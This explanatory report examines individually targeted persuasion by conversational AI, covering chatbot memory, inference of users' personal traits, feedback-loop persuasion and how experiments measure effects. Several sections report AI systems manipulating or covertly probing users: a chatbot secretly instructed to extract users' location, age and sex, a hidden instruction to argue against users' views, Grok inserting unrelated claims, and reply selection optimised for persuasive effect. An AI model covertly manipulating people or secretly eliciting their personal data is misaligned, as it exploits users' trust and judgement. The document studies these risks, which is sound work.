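# Individually targeted persuasion by AI systems and the asymmetry between system and user

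## What is individually targeted persuasion, and where does the asymmetry lie?

Individually targeted persuasion is persuasion tailored to one person, using what the persuader knows about that person or how the person reacts. Salespeople, doctors and campaigners have long done this face to face. Conversational AI systems now do it in writing, with very many people at once. The asymmetry between system and user is that the system can observe, store, compute and test far more about the user than the user can about the system.

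A person in the United States who uses the free plan of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, might ask whether they can afford to replace an old car. If memory is on, the answer can also draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and content from connected apps such as Gmail, depending on plan and region, according to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*. The system might therefore have access to a budget spreadsheet, a chat about a quarrel over spending and an email from the bank. An advertisement may appear below the answer. The ad system uses the current conversation and, if ad personalisation is on, can also use past chats and memory, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*.

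The user sees the answer, the labelled ad and sometimes a list of sources under the reply. OpenAI warns that this list may not show every factor behind a response. Users can also read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored about them, though the summary omits some details. They can switch memory off or open a temporary chat. They cannot see the instructions the company gave the model, the training behind it, or the answers other people got to the same question. The answer about the car may still be good. OpenAI states that ads do not influence answers and that advertisers see no chats, only totals such as views and clicks. Users have to take this on trust, because the screen would look the same if it were false.

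### Persuasion, manipulation and tailoring

Persuasion means changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or actions by giving them reasons or appeals that they can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgement. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) defines an AI output as manipulative if it is likely to shape what a person does, believes or prefers, works by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information, and is likely to damage the person's decision-making in the process. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) gives a test for rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny.

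Real conversations mix rational persuasion and manipulation. A fitness coach can cite the proven health benefits of exercise and, a sentence later, play on the client's shame. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to sustain in practice, and philosophers and lawyers disagree about where to draw it. Like many researchers, El-Sayed and colleagues use "persuasion" for both, so a measured "persuasive effect" can be partly due to manipulation.

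Influence also doesn't require a plan. In *Artificial Influence*, Burtell and Woodside (2023) define AI persuasion as a process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs, and they deliberately leave intent out of the definition. Their example is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer. In 2022, after long conversations with the company's language model LaMDA, he became convinced that it was sentient, although Google had no wish to convince him of this.

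Tailoring, or personalisation, means fitting a message to one person's traits, views or history. A tailored pitch for a car might stress repair bills to an anxious saver and boot space to a new parent. A system can also influence people without arguing, by shaping their information environment, which includes what it shows them, in what order and when, and what it leaves out. *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation* (Rosenberg, 2026) describes a hypothetical sports fan in smart glasses who sees a passer-by in a team jersey that advertises a bar a few blocks ahead. The passer-by is an advertisement that other people on the street may not see. No company sells this yet, but the example shows why a person cannot check an information environment by examining it more closely.

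### Five parts of the asymmetry

The asymmetry between system and user has five parts: knowledge of the other party, speed, memory, experience pooled across users, and visibility of aims. They often occur together, but they work differently and call for different remedies.

A car buyer and a dealer can size each other up, but in a conversation with a chatbot most of the information flows from the user to the system. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had stored about 80 users. About 28% contained personal data as defined by European data protection law, and 52% contained psychological insights about the user. The same users would have struggled to write down even one comparable fact about the model. The sample is small, but the entries came from real use.

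One asymmetry is speed. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with elite competitive debaters at arguing for a policy in a text chat. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words. The AI systems' replies averaged 294 words and came after a delay of less than a second.

The best-known picture of this gap comes from the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who argues that transistors can fire about 10 million times faster than brain cells. Digital minds may therefore one day run so fast, in Critch's view, that humans look to them like plants or rocks. Critch illustrates this with a video of a station platform, slowed by a factor that Critch estimates at about 100, in which the passengers hardly move. The 10 million figure is roughly a processor's billion ticks per second divided by a neuron's hundred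 firings per second, so it compares components rather than whole minds.

Readers raised the more practical objection that faster processing does not bring equal gains when something slower sets the pace. Faster processing does not make a drone fly faster, and a plan that depends on people still has to wait for them. In a persuasive conversation, the slow part is the human reader. At 240 words a minute, an ordinary adult pace, a 294-word reply takes more than a minute to read, whether the system wrote it in a second or a microsecond. One reader answered that speed still helps in other ways. A fast system can consider a sentence from several angles or look up a fact before the person notices a pause, and it can talk with thousands of people at the same time. The 10 million figure does not indicate how much this adds to persuasion, which would have to be tested by experiment.

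When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory in April 2024, it kept a list of saved facts. A year later the company added a background process that draws on past chats, and in June 2026 it announced a more capable version in *Dreaming*. In one example from the announcement, a user asks what to buy for "my underwater photography setup", and the system fills in the exact camera, housing and flash units from earlier chats.

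Users seldom choose what the system stores. Dash found that the system had created 96% of the entries without being asked, and *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports the same for 95% of 7,051 memory updates. Both figures describe individual entries; when the system keeps a continuously updated summary instead, users initiate even less. Other companies promote memory too, and Columbia Journalism Review's *Your Chatbot's Memory of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) warns that it may insulate people from the truth. Stored facts go out of date, though. OpenAI gives the example of a chatbot that recommends takeaway food in Singapore to someone who has already flown home.

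**Pooled experience.** Burtell and Woodside compare a doctor who urges a patient to exercise with an AI system with the same goal. The doctor may see the patient every few months. The system can check in as often as works best and adjust its message based on all the other patients it has dealt with, possibly more than any doctor meets in a career. ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, while each user has only their own conversations to go on. Experience is pooled only if somebody records which messages worked and feeds the results back into the system. A company may do this to make answers more accurate or to sell more, or it may not do it at all.

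**Visibility of aims.** Most customers can guess that a car dealer earns a commission, but users can't see the instructions and training that determine a chatbot's aims. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites the episode as a warning. Grok's claims stood out because they had nothing to do with the conversation. The persuasion in Velez and colleagues' own experiment was harder to spot. An ordinary-looking assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

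Showing users the system's reasoning may not close this part of the gap. In *AI and My Values* (2026), participants could read an AI's explanations of its conclusions about their values. The researchers judged that participants could not tell whether those explanations served them or a hidden objective, though the system in the study had no hidden objective. A user would also need to know what the system tells other people, because a single answer may not reveal a slant that is obvious across a thousand.

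People have some advantages too, and they can close the window. Burtell and Woodside add that a chatbot has no body language and no first-hand experience of the restaurant it recommends, and that many people distrust new technology, particularly when they distrust the company behind it.

### From mass advertising to conversation

Mass advertising had almost none of these advantages. A poster or television spot carried the same message to everybody, and the advertiser could tell only roughly, from later sales, whether it had worked. It was still worth paying for because it reached so many people. Burtell and Woodside put worldwide advertising spending in 2021 at more than $700 billion, about 0.75% of world GDP.

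With microtargeting, campaigns and companies used voter files, purchase records and social media data to choose messages for small groups or individuals. The sender now knew something about the receiver and could quickly measure success by clicks. But the receiver could not reply, and somebody still had to produce each version. Burtell and Woodside point out that a company that hires a celebrity cannot film a separate advertisement for every customer.

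Conversation removes both limits. The person volunteers information, the system writes a new message each time, and every reply shows how the person took the last message. Commercial chatbots had begun to work this way well before ChatGPT. From 2007 until IBM bought it in 2014, Liesl Yearsley ran Cognea, whose platform tens of thousands of developers used to build virtual agents. Yearsley described the experience in a 2017 MIT Technology Review article, *We Need to Talk About the Power of AI to Manipulate Humans*. People talked to the agents for longer than to human support staff doing the same job, and volunteered their dreams, details of their love lives, even passwords. "Every behavioral change we at Cognea wanted, we got," Yearsley wrote, adding that the company could double sales or increase use from a few seconds to an hour or more a day. This troubled Yearsley enough to start building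 rules into the agents to steer users' behaviour in a positive direction.

This is an insider's recollection, without data or a comparison group, so we can't tell how much of the doubling came from conversation and how much from something else, such as a better offer. It is better evidence of what a company could see and try. There is a firmer figure on engagement for Xiaoice, a companion chatbot that began at Microsoft. Its designers optimised it for the number of turns in a conversation, and sessions in their own study averaged 23 turns, compared with nine when humans texted each other.

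Burtell and Woodside expected that if such systems became strong persuaders, persuasive power would shift towards whoever had AI expertise, money and personal data, and towards actors that regulation did not reach. If a commercial provider sold persuasion as a service, money alone might be enough to gain this power. A political campaign could approach millions of people directly, without most of its door-knockers and without waiting for supporters to persuade their friends. In another scenario, a user asks a virtual partner about dinner, and it names a restaurant that has paid for the mention. Burtell and Woodside were making an argument about the future and did not test any of these claims.

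The market has since moved partway toward the restaurant scenario. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. In September, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a person who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. Unlike in the restaurant scenario, OpenAI labels its ads and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI keeps its detailed knowledge of users to itself, and advertisers pay for its use.

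### How researchers measure persuasion

Unlike Yearsley's account, an experiment measures each person's view before and after the treatment and includes a group that did not get it. In a typical design, Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to chat with an AI or a human persuader, or to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. Afterwards, everyone rated the proposal again.

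The control group matters because ratings can change without a persuader, for example when people reconsider or want to please the researcher. Suppose average agreement rises from 40 to 54 among people who met a persuader and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The effect is 12 percentage points, not 14. Random assignment matters because people who choose to discuss politics with a chatbot may be unusually easy or hard to persuade.

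Studies with different scales often report standard deviations instead, a measure of how widely answers vary between people. Velez and colleagues give one result in three units, which makes their paper a useful dictionary. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against people's views on universal basic income had these effects:

| Unit | Effect of one open conversation |
|---|---|
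| Standard deviations | 0.36 |
| Points on a five-point scale | 0.49 |
| Share of people supporting a payment of $1,500 a month | 21 percentage points |

The 21-point figure would be a landslide in a referendum, even though half a point on a five-point scale sounds minor. It is so large because many people are near the middle, where a small shift in opinion is enough to change their answer between yes and no. It also counts people, whereas the percentage points reported by Hackenburg and colleagues are points on a scale of agreement. Converted to a 0–100 scale, 0.49 of a point is about 12 points, close to the effect of about 13 points that their AI systems had relative to the control group.

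Estimates of persuasion also depend on when and how it is measured. In a side experiment on attitudes to social media, Velez and colleagues found an effect of 0.17 standard deviations, which shrank to 0.10 three weeks later. Asking people whether they felt persuaded is a poor substitute for measuring attitude change at either point. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of AI advice on decisions, warns against treating trust or likeability as signs of influence, and points to earlier work in which the models that people rated most persuasive changed their opinions least. It recommends measuring the change from a person's first judgement.

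A persuasion effect is hard to interpret without knowing what the researchers compared it with. The AI systems tested by Hackenburg and colleagues moved people about 13 points more than a neutral chat did, 8.2 points more than ordinary people recruited online, and 4.6 points more than elite debaters. All three figures describe the same AI performance. To learn what tailoring adds, a study has to compare a tailored message with an untailored one from the same system, because a comparison with no message measures the effect of the whole message. Similarly, to learn what conversation adds, a study has to compare a chat that promotes products with another format that also promotes them. In the shopping experiment of *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), promoted products in a chat swayed buyers about as often as promoted products in ordinary search results. If the researchers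 had compared the chat only with a shop that promoted nothing, they could have mistaken the effect of the promotion for the effect of the chat.

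## What can a system learn about a person without the person knowing?

A system's user model is its picture of a person's traits, beliefs and likely responses. It may be a written profile, or it may be only implicit in how the system answers. It draws on what the user states, what the system can infer from the user's wording and topics, and what the system has stored from earlier sessions.

Users tell chatbots a great deal about themselves. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected complete ChatGPT histories from paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Using a language model to sort the 1.24 million messages, they found personal information in 34.5% of them. Half of the users had revealed something within the first 14% of their history. Most of this information came out in passing. A quarter of the flagged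 messages concerned work or education, 12% concerned moods and states of mind, and less than 2% stated the user's age or gender.

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes inference from extraction with the example of Alice, who wants help with an email asking her manager for sick leave. The system can extract and store the request itself. It can also infer her position at work, her relationship with the manager and the state of her health, although she mentioned none of them.

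Stored memory can mix what a user said with what the system guessed. One of the ChatGPT users in Dash's study of memory entries asked for bands similar to Nirvana, and ChatGPT saved a note that the user loved Nirvana, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT складає психологічний профіль кожного користувача* (2026). It was a reasonable guess, but the user might have been looking for a present. Once the system has saved a guess like this, later answers can build on it as if the user had said it. OpenAI has changed the memory system since Dash collected the data, so the example doesn't show how often this happens now.

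### From an innocent sentence to a probable fact

The best-known example of inference comes from *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023). Someone on an online forum complained about a nasty intersection on their commute, where they always got stuck waiting for a hook turn. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, inferred that the writer came from Melbourne. The hook turn is a traffic manoeuvre used particularly there, and the word "commute" makes the writer more likely to be a resident than a tourist.

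A long history can reveal a lot about a person even when no single message does, because such clues add up. Suppose that 1% of the forum's users live in Melbourne, and that they are 200 times as likely as other users to mention a hook turn. Before the comment, the odds that the writer lives there are 1 to 99. The comment multiplies those odds by 200, to about 2 to 1, a probability of 67%. If the writer also mentions something that is ten times as common among people from Melbourne, and the two clues are independent, the odds rise to about 20 to 1, or 95%. The numbers are invented, and a language model doesn't do this calculation explicitly.

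People can unintentionally reveal their age and occupation in the same way. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes that turning 30 was no big deal and that "folks respected me driving them around more". The writer is at least 30 and probably drives a taxi. Inferring income usually takes one more step, such as estimating a likely salary from a person's job and city, or what they can afford from the kind of holiday they are planning.

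A system can infer a person's worry from two facts that each look harmless. In an example from Monteiro and colleagues, a user writes in a sick-leave request that she has woken up with a fever again and that she can still send a client some work that night. Their software inferred, with 78% confidence, that she may feel under pressure to work while ill.

### How often are the guesses right?

Staab and colleagues carried out the first broad test. They read 520 public Reddit profiles and noted what they could tell about each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, relationship status, education, occupation and income. GPT-4 then inferred the same attributes from the comments alone. Its first guess matched the human label in 85.5% of cases, and one of its first three guesses matched in 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (98%) and least accurate on income (63%, from only 40 cases). It was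 about 240 times faster than the human readers and cost a hundredth as much.

However, the 85.5% measures agreement with careful human readers, because nobody asked the Reddit users themselves. It also excludes every attribute those readers were unsure about, which left about two of the eight attributes for the average profile. GPT-4 was very good at identifying the attributes a profile revealed, but most profiles revealed only some of the eight.

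Staab and colleagues ran the comments through a commercial tool that removed the places, dates, numbers and organisations it recognised. GPT-4 still named the right location in about 55% of cases, down from 86%. The tool was most effective where people had stated a fact outright. It made little difference in the hardest cases, where the clue was a turn of phrase or a local habit.

A chatbot can also draw out personal facts through conversation. In another test, Staab and colleagues told a GPT-4 chatbot to be an engaging conversation partner while secretly finding out where the user lived and their age and sex. GPT-4 also played the user, because the researchers thought it unethical to try this on real people, and it was told not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still guessed correctly 59% of the time. The result shows that someone could build such a chatbot, but it is a poor guide to how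 often the chatbot would succeed with real people.

Zaman and Garimella had a firmer yardstick, because the 1,057 users in their main analysis had reported their own age, gender and country. The researchers first removed messages in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. Then they asked Llama 3.3, a freely downloadable model from Meta, to guess the three attributes from what was left. They scored it with F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (P), the share of "Brazil" guesses that are right, with recall (R), the share of actual Brazilians that the model finds:

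F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Averaged over the groups, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. Country was sometimes easy to infer, since Brazilians tend to write in Portuguese. When the model settled on the right answer, it had typically done so within the first 5% of the user's messages for country and gender, and within the first 70% for age.

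For 212 of the Indian users, the researchers could compare ChatGPT logs with Google search and YouTube histories. ChatGPT logs were the most informative about age, education and voting preference, while searches were more informative about religion, gender and income. Even so, the score for voting preference was only 0.52, so a political campaign relying on ChatGPT logs would get many wrong guesses.

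### Personality is harder to read

Psychologists commonly describe personality by the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and emotional stability. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (Peters, Cerf and Matz, 2024) tested how well a GPT-4 chatbot could infer these traits from conversation. The chatbot did best when instructed to draw out relevant information, and its estimates then had an average correlation of 0.44 with people's traits. That correlation accounts for about a fifth of the differences between people.

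In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) studied ordinary chatbot use, in which the chatbot isn't conducting an assessment. They collected 62,090 real ChatGPT chats from 668 people and trained a small language model to sort the users into three classes on each personality trait. The model beat random guessing in several cases but not all. Chats about relationships and personal reflection were especially revealing about extraversion, with accuracy 44% above the baseline. This is a relative gain, which would lift a baseline of 33%, for example, to about 48%.

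A model that predicted personality from chat history was at best 61% accurate, Desmarais reported in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (2026). It was more accurate for agreeableness and emotional stability than for conscientiousness, and it improved with longer histories. A larger model might do better, but for now the evidence that everyday chats reveal personality is much weaker than the evidence that they reveal where someone lives.

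### What a single conversation can reveal

Conversations about mental health can expose more personal information than most. In *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026) simulated such conversations using 240 profiles from a US national health survey. Each profile had 21 attributes, including age, occupation, depression and past counselling. One AI model played the person and was told to treat personal information as private. A second model, which had not seen the profile, played a supportive chatbot. The researchers then gave the transcript to a model that had up to three guesses at each attribute.

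| Conversation | Attributes right on first guess | Attributes right within three guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 6.9 of 21 | 8.5 of 21 |
| Most extreme | 11 of 21 | 15 of 21 |

The most extreme conversation revealed that a woman was 43, worked as a medical practitioner, lived with her child, and had anxiety and depression. It also revealed that she had received counselling in the past year but was no longer in therapy. A colleague could probably recognise her from these details.

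The first-guess figures are safer to rely on because one of the attributes was a distress score with only three levels, so a model allowed three guesses would always get it right. The typical result is still high for one chat, in which the simulated user wrote about 12 messages. More distressed users did not expose more about themselves, and longer conversations exposed only slightly more.

Wang, Keedy and colleagues compared the synthetic conversations with transcripts of real counselling sessions and found signs of about nine attributes per conversation in both. But the simulated users revealed the severity of their depression about three times as often as real clients did, while real clients revealed their sex and age much more often. The study therefore probably overstates how much people reveal about their mental health and understates how much they reveal about their demographics. The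 researchers had no profiles of the real clients to check guesses against, so the accuracy figures apply only to simulated people.

### Where inference fails

Inference works by what is typical, so it fails for people who are unusual for their group. Zaman and Garimella's results differ sharply from group to group:

| Attribute | Share of each group that the model identified correctly |
|---|---|
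| Gender | Men 89%, women 50% |
| Age | 18–24: 69%, 25–34: 51%, 35–44: 35%, 45 and over: 0% |
| Country | India 95%, Brazil 81%, Nigeria 75%, Pakistan 53% |

The model's written explanations show why. It took questions about software or finance as a sign that the user was male, technical skill as a sign that the user was Western, fluent English as a sign that the user was American, and an interest in anything current as a sign that the user was young. It could therefore mistake a Pakistani woman who writes code in good English for an American man. A persuader who relied on this user model would tailor the message to traits she doesn't have.

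Other errors come from reading too much into a request. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, had people check the attributes that a model extracted from real and synthetic conversations. The share they judged doubtful or wrong was 22 percentage points higher for the real conversations. In just over half of the doubtful cases, the model had overgeneralised, for example by concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. In another 16%, it had mistaken the content of a task for a fact about the user, for example by concluding from a fictional cover letter that the user had five years of experience in marketing.

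The checkers were strangers who often disagreed with each other, so the exact percentages are uncertain. The direction of the difference still matters, because much research on user models relies on synthetic conversations and may make inference look easier than it is. Some of these errors are easy to fix. When Zhang and colleagues added a small program that sent unsupported attributes back for revision, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to more than 90% in a trial with 250 attributes.

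### What do users think a system can infer?

Wang, Taft and colleagues showed 240 adults in the United States four short comments each and asked which of eight attributes an AI model could infer from them. A model could infer only one attribute from each comment. Participants recognised it 48% of the time, when random answers would have scored 40%. They did best with location (67%) and worst with occupation (21%), and those who used chatbots every day did no better than those who rarely used them. Participants also expected models to infer many attributes that the comments did not reveal.

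The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked participants to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. ChatGPT succeeded with 50% of comments on the same task. A specialised privacy tool succeeded with at most 24% of the comments in which it found anything to remove. One comment began "MBA felt right" and described doors opening "career-wise & personally". One participant hid the qualification by changing "MBA" to "my degree", while another deleted "career-wise" but left "MBA" in place.

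Most people paraphrased, which was the least effective strategy. The researchers examined 124 rewrites, chosen to include similar numbers of successes and failures, and found that 37% of the paraphrases worked. Replacing a detail with something more general worked in 67% of cases, and making the statement ambiguous worked in 71%. Because the sample was chosen this way, these rates are useful only for comparing strategies. The task is harder in real life because nobody tells the user which attribute to hide, but people might also try harder with their own secrets than with a stranger's comment.

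Monteiro and colleagues had eighteen regular ChatGPT users rate 215 of the conclusions that software had drawn about them from their own private chat histories. The users judged 77% to be accurate. People readily accept vague descriptions of their character, so their ratings are weaker evidence than a match with a questionnaire would be. The group was also small and unusually familiar with AI.

The participants were calmer than much of the privacy debate suggests. They were mostly curious, with an average comfort rating of 4 out of 5, and one compared the experience to reading a journal. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one conclusion. Comfort was lowest, at 1.7, when a conclusion was both intrusive and surprising. One participant, whom the software had described as possibly socially isolated, said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the conclusion, but she hadn't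 expected the system to reach it from her earlier chats.

Comfort also depended on who would use the information. Average comfort was 3.75 when the AI platform used a conclusion to improve its conversations, 2.58 when advertisers used it to target ads, and 2.34 when outside apps used it to act on the person's behalf. ChatGPT's own ad targeting falls between the first two cases.

The gap in knowledge is therefore well established for ordinary facts such as country, gender or occupation. A system can often work these out without being told, and users are poor at predicting which facts it can infer from what they write. The evidence is thinner for personality and voting preference, which a persuader might value more. A system may also be unable to use what it infers to persuade. For example, it may correctly conclude that a user is introverted but have no argument that works better on introverts.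 Even using personal facts to make an answer more helpful has proved difficult. When Zhang and colleagues gave models relevant facts about a user, people judged the personalised answers no better than generic ones in 55% of cases.

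## How does a system adjust to a person from moment to moment?

A persuader that knows little about a person can still watch how the person reacts. A car salesperson who sees a customer frown at the price may start talking about fuel costs, and a chatbot can make the same switch when the customer types that the car is too expensive. *The Manipulation Problem* (Rosenberg, 2023) describes such a conversation as a feedback loop in which the system tries to influence the user, senses the reaction, adjusts its tactics and repeats.

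The idea comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering something towards a goal by continually measuring it. Rosenberg's example is a thermostat. A homeowner sets it to 20 degrees, the thermometer reads 18, and the thermostat turns up the heating until the gap closes. Each part has a counterpart in a persuasive conversation:

| Part of the loop | Heating | Persuasive chatbot |
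|---|---|---|
| What the loop controls | The house | The user |
| Target | The temperature the homeowner wants | The aim of a sponsor, such as a company or a government |
| Sensor | Thermometer | Software that assesses the user's replies, and perhaps their voice and face |
| Controller | Thermostat | The AI model that decides what to write next |
| Influence | Heat | Arguments, questions and tone |

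A homeowner chooses the temperature of the house they live in, but in the conversation Rosenberg describes, a third party sets the target, and the user may not know what it is.

The thermostat analogy is limited because a chatbot can't measure belief directly, as a thermometer measures temperature. It has to infer belief from signs such as the words "fair point", which may only be polite. An argument can also strengthen the view it attacks, whereas heating a house always makes it warmer. Rosenberg expected AI systems to overcome the measurement problem by detecting fleeting facial expressions, blood flow under the skin and changes in pupil size. He wanted regulators to ban platforms from using people's reactions to adjust persuasion in real time. The paper was a forecast and included no experiment.

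### One chat, one user, all users

A language model can adapt within a conversation without learning anything permanent. It processes the conversation so far each time it writes a reply, so an objection in the user's last message changes the next reply. The adjustment is lost when the conversation ends unless the system saves it.

A system needs memory to adapt to a user across sessions. Rosenberg expected platforms to record whether each person responds best to facts, to emotional appeals or to pressure on their insecurities. A memory feature could store this as easily as it stores the name of a user's camera. Learning which approach works on a person is harder, because people rarely change their minds during a chat and even more rarely say that they have.

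To adapt a system across all users rather than to one person, the developer records many people's reactions to many messages, then uses the results to train the model or to choose between its replies. For example, in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) used 56,283 conversations between GPT-4o and British adults to train a second model to predict how much a reply would change the person's opinion, given the conversation so far. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect.

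Selecting replies from among several drafts made freely downloadable Llama models 2.3 percentage points more persuasive. Commercial models gained only 0.6 points on average, possibly because their drafts were more alike. The selected replies also tended to contain more factual claims, so part of the gain may have come from replies that would have been more persuasive to anyone, rather than from a closer fit to the person in the conversation.

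### How an algorithm learns which message works

A system can also learn from reactions with a much simpler method called a contextual bandit. The name comes from "one-armed bandits", or slot machines. A gambler who faces several machines with unknown odds has to decide whether to stay with the one that has paid best so far or try the others. "Contextual" means the algorithm takes the circumstances into account before it chooses.

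In each round the algorithm records the context, picks a message, records whether the person took the intended action, and updates its estimate of how well that message works in that context. It gets no data on how the person would have responded to the other messages. If it always sent the message with the highest estimate, it could get stuck with a poor one that happened to do well early on, so it sometimes has to try others.

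Take an app that helps someone walk more and has three kinds of reminder: plain ("Time for a walk"), progress ("1,200 steps to go") and route ("The park is ten minutes away"). For each one it calculates:

estimated success rate = (walks + 1) / (reminders sent + 2)

The added 1 and 2 start every reminder at 50% and keep a single result from pushing the estimate to 0% or 100%. Nine times out of ten, on average, the app sends the reminder with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. The rest of the time it picks any of the three at random. Its first six working days might go like this:

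| Day | Reminder sent | Reason | Walk? | Plain | Progress | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Plain | Tie | No | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | Progress | Tie | Yes | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 3 | Progress | Highest estimate | No | 33% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | Route | Tie | Yes | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | Route | Highest estimate | Yes | 33% | 50% | 75% |
| 6 | Plain | Random pick | Yes | 50% | 50% | 75% |

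On day 5, for example, the person has walked after both route reminders, so the estimated success rate is (2 + 1) / (2 + 2), or 75%. On Saturday the app uses a separate set of estimates, because a reminder that gets someone out of the office at lunchtime may fail at the weekend. With many different contexts, it would take too long to collect enough data for separate estimates, so practical versions use a statistical model that predicts success from all the circumstances together.

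The app now favours one reminder, although it has no information about why this person goes for walks. That choice may be wrong, since two walks after two reminders could easily be luck. The app's choices also depend on what the designers count as success. If they count taps on the notification instead of walks, the algorithm will favour reminders that people tap, even if they don't then go for a walk.

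A persuasive chatbot could use the same method. The context would be the user's last message, the choices might be a statistic, a question or a story, and success might be a purchase.

### What a million users reveal and one user can't see

Six days of reminders can't settle which one works best, but a company with enough users could find out in a day. Suppose it randomly splits 1,000,000 users between two wordings of a message, and about half of the people in each group respond. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the measured difference. With a response rate *p* and groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people, it is:

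SE = √( *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₁ + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*₂ )

The company's standard error is √(0.25/500,000 + 0.25/500,000) = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. If one user compares 100 of their own exchanges, 50 with each wording, the standard error is √(0.25/50 + 0.25/50) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

If one wording really works 2 percentage points better, the difference is 20 times the standard error in the company's data on a million people, so the company can easily detect it. In a single user's data it is a fifth of the standard error, and the user can't distinguish it from chance. The user would need about 20,000 exchanges for an 80% chance of detecting it, which would take almost two years at 30 a day. They would also have to know which wording they had received each time and what the alternative was. A million people is less than 0.1% of ChatGPT's weekly users.

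A difference this small hardly matters to the user, because it changes the outcome of one exchange in fifty, but it gives the company 20,000 more responses per million people. If one wording worked 30 percentage points better, an attentive user could notice it within 100 exchanges. The asymmetry between system and user therefore matters most for small influences on a large number of people.

The company's result is also only an average, so it doesn't show which wording works better on a particular user. Precision falls quickly as the company looks at narrower groups. In a group of 1,000 people, split evenly between the two wordings, the standard error is already 3.2 points.

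### Does responding to the user make a chatbot more persuasive?

One way to study how a system adjusts to a person is to compare a conversation with a fixed message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had some people read a 200-word persuasive message written by an AI model and others talk with the same model. The conversation was more persuasive than the message by 2.9 percentage points (41%) with GPT-4o and by 3.6 points (52%) with GPT-4.5.

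*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found no such gain. In two experiments with about 1,800 Americans each, GPT-4 argued against people's views on immigration or on teachers' politics in the classroom, either in a single message or over six turns of conversation. Most versions moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points, and a direct argument in conversation did no better than one generic message. The weakest version was a "motivational interview", in which the chatbot mainly drew out the person's own thoughts. This result counts against the feedback account, because the interview relied most heavily on what the person said.

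The experiments were large enough to detect differences of about 2 points, so chance probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Argyle and colleagues' conversations lasted a few minutes at most, while Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' averaged nine minutes. A nine-minute conversation can also contain far more arguments than a 200-word text, so the conversation's advantage may come partly from the amount of material.

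Alavi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Games That Teach, Chats That Convince*, controlled for this by presenting the same five arguments and facts about recycling or public transport as an essay, a chat or a text-based game. In one chat, the bot mentioned that commuters could save $10,000 a year and asked what the participant would do with the money. When the participant said they wanted a new laptop and phone, the bot praised the idea and moved on to another of the five facts, about emissions. People rated the chat best and considered the topic more important afterwards. But these results were self-reported, and an experience can feel more persuasive than it is.

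In experiments, participants explained why they believed a conspiracy theory, and a chatbot answered their particular reasons. According to the summary in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), this reduced their belief when the chatbot offered factual counterevidence, but the effect disappeared when researchers told it to persuade without any. A reply tailored to a person's objection therefore seems to need facts that answer the objection to be persuasive.

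Adaptation can also weaken a persuader. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues had 266 people either debate an opposing chatbot for at least ten minutes or reflect on a fixed statement. On a five-point scale, people's opinions changed by an average of 0.87 points after debating a standard chatbot and 0.75 after reading the statement, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot's own position shifted by 1.19 points, mostly towards the user's. When the chatbot had information about the user, its position shifted even more, by 1.48 points. The study was too small to rule out a modest effect on people, and it counted opinion changes in either direction. Still, it shows that a model that responds closely to the user may be giving up the position it was meant to argue for.

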